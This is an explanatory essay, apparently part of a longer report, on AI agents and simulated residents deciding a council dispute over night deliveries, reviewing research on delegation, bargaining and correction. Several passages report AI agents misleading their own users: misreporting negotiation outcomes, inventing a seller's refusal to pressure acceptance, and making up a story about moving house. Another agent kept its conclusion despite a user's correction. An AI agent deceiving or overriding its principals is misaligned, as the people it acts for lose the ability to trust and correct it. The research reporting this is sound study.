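Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, found that mentioning AI can make people less willing to join a public discussion. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, each of whom read six descriptions of public discussions. In three, AI performed a task such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating, and in the other three, humans did. When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower, and they rated the quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower. These differences are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations.

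The penalty nearly disappeared among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI. It also varied by task. People were wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but they didn't mind AI fact-checkers. Users of the Habermas Machine, by contrast, preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think experience may explain the difference, since their respondents had only read about the technology. They worry that people who distrust AI will stay away from discussions that use it. Simulating those people instead would probably offend them.

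The survey also found that income, education and young children made no clear difference to people's interest in taking part. Full-time workers were slightly more interested than others. The survey measured only stated interest, and a lack of time or money may matter more when people have to turn up.

These respondents were judging AI that helped people deliberate, and AI that replaces them may provoke stronger objections. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2020 German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in which people considered fully autonomous AI decisions illegitimate, but viewed AI more favourably when it supported human decision-makers.

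People may also treat one another worse when they think they are dealing with AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed 2,234 participants who bargained online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which were worth money. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human, and none knew their own label.

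In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI were included in slightly fewer deals, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed.

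The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human, although the data don't rule out a small improvement. The tenant might therefore get a worse deal by sending an AI agent to bargain with the shops than by going herself, even if the agent negotiated equally well. The experiment used a simple game with American participants and no real AI, so the penalty in actual negotiations could be larger or smaller. A simulation of the whole negotiation could avoid this penalty by leaving out the labels, but the real residents would still know that an AI had produced the deal.

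### Why acceptance isn't legitimacy

People can accept a decision that nobody had the right to make, so the council can't establish its right to decide by surveying residents after the first month of deliveries. Fulay and colleagues arranged every result in advance so that participants lost, and chose which profiles to show so that the average predicted support matched the result. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but after hearing their own recording became convinced, correctly, that the profiles were genuine. Arranging the results was a reasonable way to study losing, but a council that did the same could increase residents' trust without gaining any right to decide for them.

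Unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee fairness. In the bargaining experiment, players accepted deals in which some of them received less because of a label they couldn't see. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard that checks only who takes part in a decision would miss these differences.

A decision can also be legitimate without acceptance. Suppose the vans win a fair and correctly counted vote, but many of the losers reject the result. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants said they would assume that the organisers had listened if the result went their way, but wouldn't feel heard if it didn't. If the council needed such people's acceptance, anyone could block a decision by rejecting it. Attitudes to AI may also change over the next ten years while the council's procedure stays the same, and a binding simulation that residents resent today wouldn't gain the right to decide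 just because they had got used to chatbots.

Lazar and Manuali's argument is about whether the losers have good reason to accept a result, not how many of them do. The council should still pay attention to acceptance, since residents who reject a rule may break it, and their complaints may reveal a real fault. If the tenant says she doesn't trust the predicted votes, the council would do better to show her the vote predicted for her and ask whether it is right than to show her a reassuring video about the system.

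## Agents that act for people who can correct them

The council could offer the tenant a delegated agent instead of predicting her vote. She would tell it about the baby and the reversing alarms, and authorise it to negotiate with agents for the shops, the haulier and her neighbours. She could read what it had said, change its instructions, or dismiss it and speak for herself.

This meets part of Hayek's objection, because the council no longer has to gather everyone's circumstances before a deal can be made. The tenant's agent can turn down an offer without telling the council why, much as a shopper can refuse a price. It can also check with her about new developments, such as the haulier's electric vans. But it has only what she has told it and what is in her records, so her tacit knowledge is still missing. And if it answers the shops' offer of £200 without checking with her, she never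 has to work out how much she values quiet nights.

Delegation also partly answers the objection about consent, because the tenant has authorized an agent to act for her. But she has agreed to be represented, not to accept any terms the agent negotiates. People who hire a lawyer normally keep the right to approve a settlement. And because the street needs one rule, she may lose even if her agent represents her perfectly.

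### A price for driving past the window

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the most ambitious plan for such agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if transaction costs were low. These costs are the trouble and expense of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Krier expects AI agents to cut them so far that people could make deals over nuisances too small to negotiate about today.

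In his main example, the agent of a resident whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a high price to enter the street. An approaching truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour, and the truck either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their price, because the residents want her to get through. On the shopping street, a lorry might pay most households if it comes at midnight and the nurse if it comes at noon, when she is asleep, which is more precise than any single ban could be.

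Krier separates two kinds of negotiation. In commercial matters such as delivery routes, the outcome depends on what people are willing to pay. In matters of community values, such as a neighbourhood's character, each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. He doesn't explain who decides which kind a dispute is, and some disputes fit both. He lets prices settle whether a developer can put up an ugly building in a residential area, though that also affects the neighbourhood's character. Night deliveries could also be treated as either kind. The shops would probably do better under payment and the residents under equal votes, because residents outnumber shops, so the choice of negotiation could determine who wins.

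If every owner has to agree to a deal, any of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that owners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He says honesty is then the best policy, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and won't increase anyone's payment.

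That holds only if the figures people enter don't affect the price. Suppose five households would accept no less than £100, £120, £150, £200 and £600. The lowest common price that satisfies all of them is £600. If the last household claims to need £700, the price rises to £700 for everyone, and that household gains from the lie as long as the shops can still afford the deal.

He adds two safeguards. People who persistently name very high prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. Any group that blocks a project would have to compensate the people who would have benefited. These rules penalise bluffing, but they also penalise people who are telling the truth. If the nurse really would need £5,000 a year to put up with the noise and said so, a 5% fee would cost her £250. If residents had to compensate the shops for keeping the ban, their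 disagreement point would be worse than it is now.

Krier accepts several objections. Bargaining must start from somebody's right, either to make noise or to have quiet, and the choice of right determines who pays whom. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash, and people tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. To limit inequality, he suggests publicly funded agents, modeled on public defenders, or credits that everyone can spend on computing.

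He also accepts that courts must step in when a trucking company refuses to pay the fee, and that no outside authority can make a government keep its own promises. Some risks can't be priced. The state has to stop someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, rather than bargain with them. After these concessions, the agents would take over the haggling on the shopping street, but the council would still decide which rights each side starts with and enforce the deals.

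### Whose agent is it?

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect large savings in searching, negotiating and writing contracts if such agents become common in markets. They also describe how an agent can get its owner's preferences wrong, either because the owner can't state them fully or because the agent misunderstands what the owner states. Both problems grow with the number of things the owner cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. By this measure, an agent can represent a shop that wants a delivery slot more easily than a tenant who wants to sleep.

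Shahidi and colleagues think agents could also help people discover what they want. An agent might notice that a house-hunter keeps picking homes with large windows near parks, and ask about it. To be trustworthy, the agent would have to judge when to act alone and when to check with its owner. They treat making that judgment as an unsolved design problem.

They distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents are easier to set up and work better with the platform's systems, but they may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform. If the council's software supplier also worked for the haulier, the tenant would have good reason to bring her own agent, though the platform might restrict it.

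Agents can also cause congestion by reducing the effort it takes to act. When AI makes applying for a job almost effortless, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right candidate. A letter to the council now takes somebody an evening, which shows that the writer cares. If 400 agents object automatically to every van, the council learns very little from an objection.

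### Votes for small shareholders

Company elections may be an easier place to try delegation than town politics. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing much about their views. Some managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative. It would learn from questions and interviews and estimate the probability that the investor supports a proposal. After it explained its vote, the investor could correct it.

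The fund would weight each probability by the size of the investment. Suppose three investors hold 45%, 30% and 25% of a fund, and their representatives put the probability of support at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Total support is

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.575

The proposal has a majority. But the paper also allows the fund to round each investor's support to a yes or a no before adding up the votes, and support then falls to 45%. To check the result, an investor would need to know which method the fund used as well as what her own representative did.

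Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear who would be accountable for a misrepresented vote, and that investors might pay even less attention once an AI votes on their behalf. They reply that most small investors don't vote now, so a representative could give them more influence than they have. This argument is stronger for funds than for a street where residents can easily vote.

They also hope that representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge, and they cite Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition. As with Yudkowsky's proposal, the system then becomes difficult to correct, because it can dismiss any objection as uninformed. The paper partly guards against this by suggesting that the AI present such predictions to investors to consider and confirm.

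### Habermolt in practice

Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, shows what people do when they can correct the agents that act for them. By May 2026 it held 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 deliberations. A user's agent first interviews them in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a text file, its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion in each on the user's behalf. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

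Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation, and any agent may propose a statement for the whole group if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks the candidate statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method. A statement that beats every other head-to-head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the chains of victories that link each pair, measuring each chain by its narrowest victory. Like other rules that follow head-to-head majorities, the Schulze method lacks the Borda count's proven protection against scattered errors in the rankings.

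Users can edit the memory, an opinion, a ranking or a proposed statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. When somebody proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Once a week, another AI model looks for the action most likely to misrepresent each user, and the platform emails that action to the user for review.

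The agents' opinions were more alike when the user wasn't involved. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

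Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may already have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But 36 people are unlikely to have started a sentence the same way, so the language model's tendencies probably replaced some of the differences between its users.

Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform ever revised one. A few of the eight left a record of what was wrong. Some softened claims that were too strong, for example by describing AI as "supporting infrastructure" instead of "essential infrastructure". The platform's instructions probably contributed to the overstatement, because they require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid words like "however". Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one user couldn't understand the agent's prose.

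Correction didn't always work. One user objected that central planning in the Soviet Union had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of a world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction affects only what the agent writes from then on. If it has misrepresented someone in twenty earlier deliberations, that person has to find and fix each error.

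Low and colleagues also tested whether the winning statements were useful to policymakers. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, with two AI models as judges. Habermolt's own method was the most representative, in that the judges most often chose its statement over a standard AI summary as the better fit for an agent's profile and opinion. But its statements were not very specific. They averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other on a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy), while an AI model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

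The two aims might conflict. Nearly everyone on the shopping street could accept "deliveries should respect residents' sleep", but many would reject "electric vans only, until eleven, with a £200 fine". The evidence for a conflict is mixed, though. One judge preferred the specific statement to the standard summary only 26% of the time, while the other preferred it 87% of the time, nearly as often as Habermolt's own statement. No users judged the statements. Low and colleagues suggest having an AI rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. If the council did this, residents would need to approve the new version, because they disagree about the details.

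### Agents that traded real belongings

The best field test of negotiating agents so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the office messaging system, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. On average, participants rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

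The company also ran three versions of the market without real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

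People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. The average fairness rating for deals was 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

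The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues for small sums, so the results may not carry over to people with more at stake. Some of the agents' errors would matter more in other settings. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, and another made up a story about moving house. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents in the real world should leave people out of the negotiation.

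An experiment closer to the council's problem took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in California. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* explains that Krier's essay helped to inspire it, and that the organisers planned to give attendees personal agents that could arrange meetings and take part in community decisions. They expected about 150 people on site at a time. Attendees could all go home by the end of the month, so even a great success there would be little evidence of how such agents would work among neighbours who have to live with a bad deal for years.

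### When delegation turns back into simulation

An agent that nobody checks is just a preference model whose output is attributed to its owner. Suppose agents misstate the views of 100 of the street's 400 households, and people correct them as rarely as Habermolt's users did. Only about nine of those 100 households would fix the mistake. Misrepresented people may be more likely to correct their agents, but only if they check them. The council can't treat the other households' silence as approval, because it doesn't know whether they read what their agents said.

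Low enrolment creates a similar problem. If only 2% of households set up an agent, as in Vanguard's pilot, the council would have eight agents and would be strongly tempted to generate the other 392 from its files. Those 392 would be simulations, even if they used the same software and took part in the same negotiation.

Shared defaults can undermine delegation even when everyone has enrolled. If hundreds of agents fill gaps in their memories with the same language model's opinion, that opinion gets hundreds of votes. Letting people bring their own agents may not fix this. On Habermolt, opinions from outside agents, which probably ran on a wider range of models, were as similar to one another as opinions from the platform's own agents were.

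That result does make unequal agents easier to deal with. If using different models adds little variety of opinion, the council loses little by giving everyone the same strong model. It would have good reason to, since the employees with Haiku had grounds to complain but didn't know it. The tenant can correct her agent's account of what she wants, but she can't tell from a signed deal that a better agent would have got her another £50.

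A strong agent may also need limits on how it treats the other side. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Lawyers also answer to professional bodies that can discipline them. Shahidi and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether the user or the company should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

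### Approval, spot checks and withdrawal

The most obvious remedy is to require the user's approval before a deal binds anyone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight AI models. In some, an agent received written instructions and bargained alone. In others, it could consult its user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user talked to the agent only at the start, and disappeared when the user left everything to the agent.

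Approval therefore does little to help someone who clicks "accept" without thinking. Even the gain for active users may not carry over to the street's negotiation over hours, windows and vans. It was largest in simple contests over money, such as splitting $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two games in which players divided several kinds of goods are more like the street's negotiation, and they showed no clear gain.

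Pan and colleagues also found that agents misled their own users. In about 13% of negotiations, the agent misreported what had happened. One pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. The overall rate of misleading users ranged from 1.6% for one model to 50% for another. The experiment had no human users, and real people might catch more of this or less. Either way, the council's platform should show the tenant the actual offers and terms, so that she doesn't have to rely on her agent's summary.

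Human review may also reduce what people gain from using AI agents. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves that players could change, in another an AI coach commented on their plans, and in a third they could let an AI delegate trade for them but couldn't veto its trades. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. But groups gained more than earlier groups without AI only in the game with the delegate. The difference was about eight percentage points of the maximum possible gain, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

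Zhu and colleagues think people spoiled good suggestions by changing them into cautious, even-looking swaps. However, players had only a minute per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds of that. The AI also already had the chips' fixed values, so a player's changes gave it no new information about what the player wanted. The tenant's changes could reveal what she wants, for example if she mentions the beeping. The council could let her set a price range in advance for single deliveries, because approving each van would be a nuisance, and ask for her explicit approval of any rule that will last for years.

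Spot checks could catch errors that owners don't look for. The council would pick households at random, ask them the question directly, and only then show them what their agent had said, because people may go along with an answer they have already seen. If agents were wrong about one household in ten, a check of 30 households would find at least one error about 96% of the time. As with preference models, the tenants above the shops would need a separate check.

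The evidence for spot checks is indirect. Topic interviews on Habermolt produced more varied opinions than those the agents wrote from memory, which suggests that asking people again captures something the agents' memory misses. But nobody there compared an agent's opinion with one its user had written independently. Fulay and colleagues propose a similar test for shareholders, which would compare predictions with investors' real votes.

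A right to withdraw has even less evidence behind it. Habermolt lets users withdraw an opinion, but they rarely revise, which suggests that few would withdraw without a prompt. Zhu and colleagues recommend a "veto window", a period in which the owner can cancel a delegate's action, but they didn't test one. The window has to close eventually, because the haulier won't buy electric vans if any household can cancel the deal next year. Two weeks might be enough for a delivery rule, which could then be renegotiated after a fixed term.

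If the tenant dismisses her agent, she also has to be able to negotiate or vote herself, and the council shouldn't replace the agent with a prediction based on the agent's memory. Otherwise she would have less control after withdrawing than before, because she could no longer correct how the system represented her. Losers' consent may also depend on this option to take part directly, since residents who could have stepped in have less reason to reject the result.
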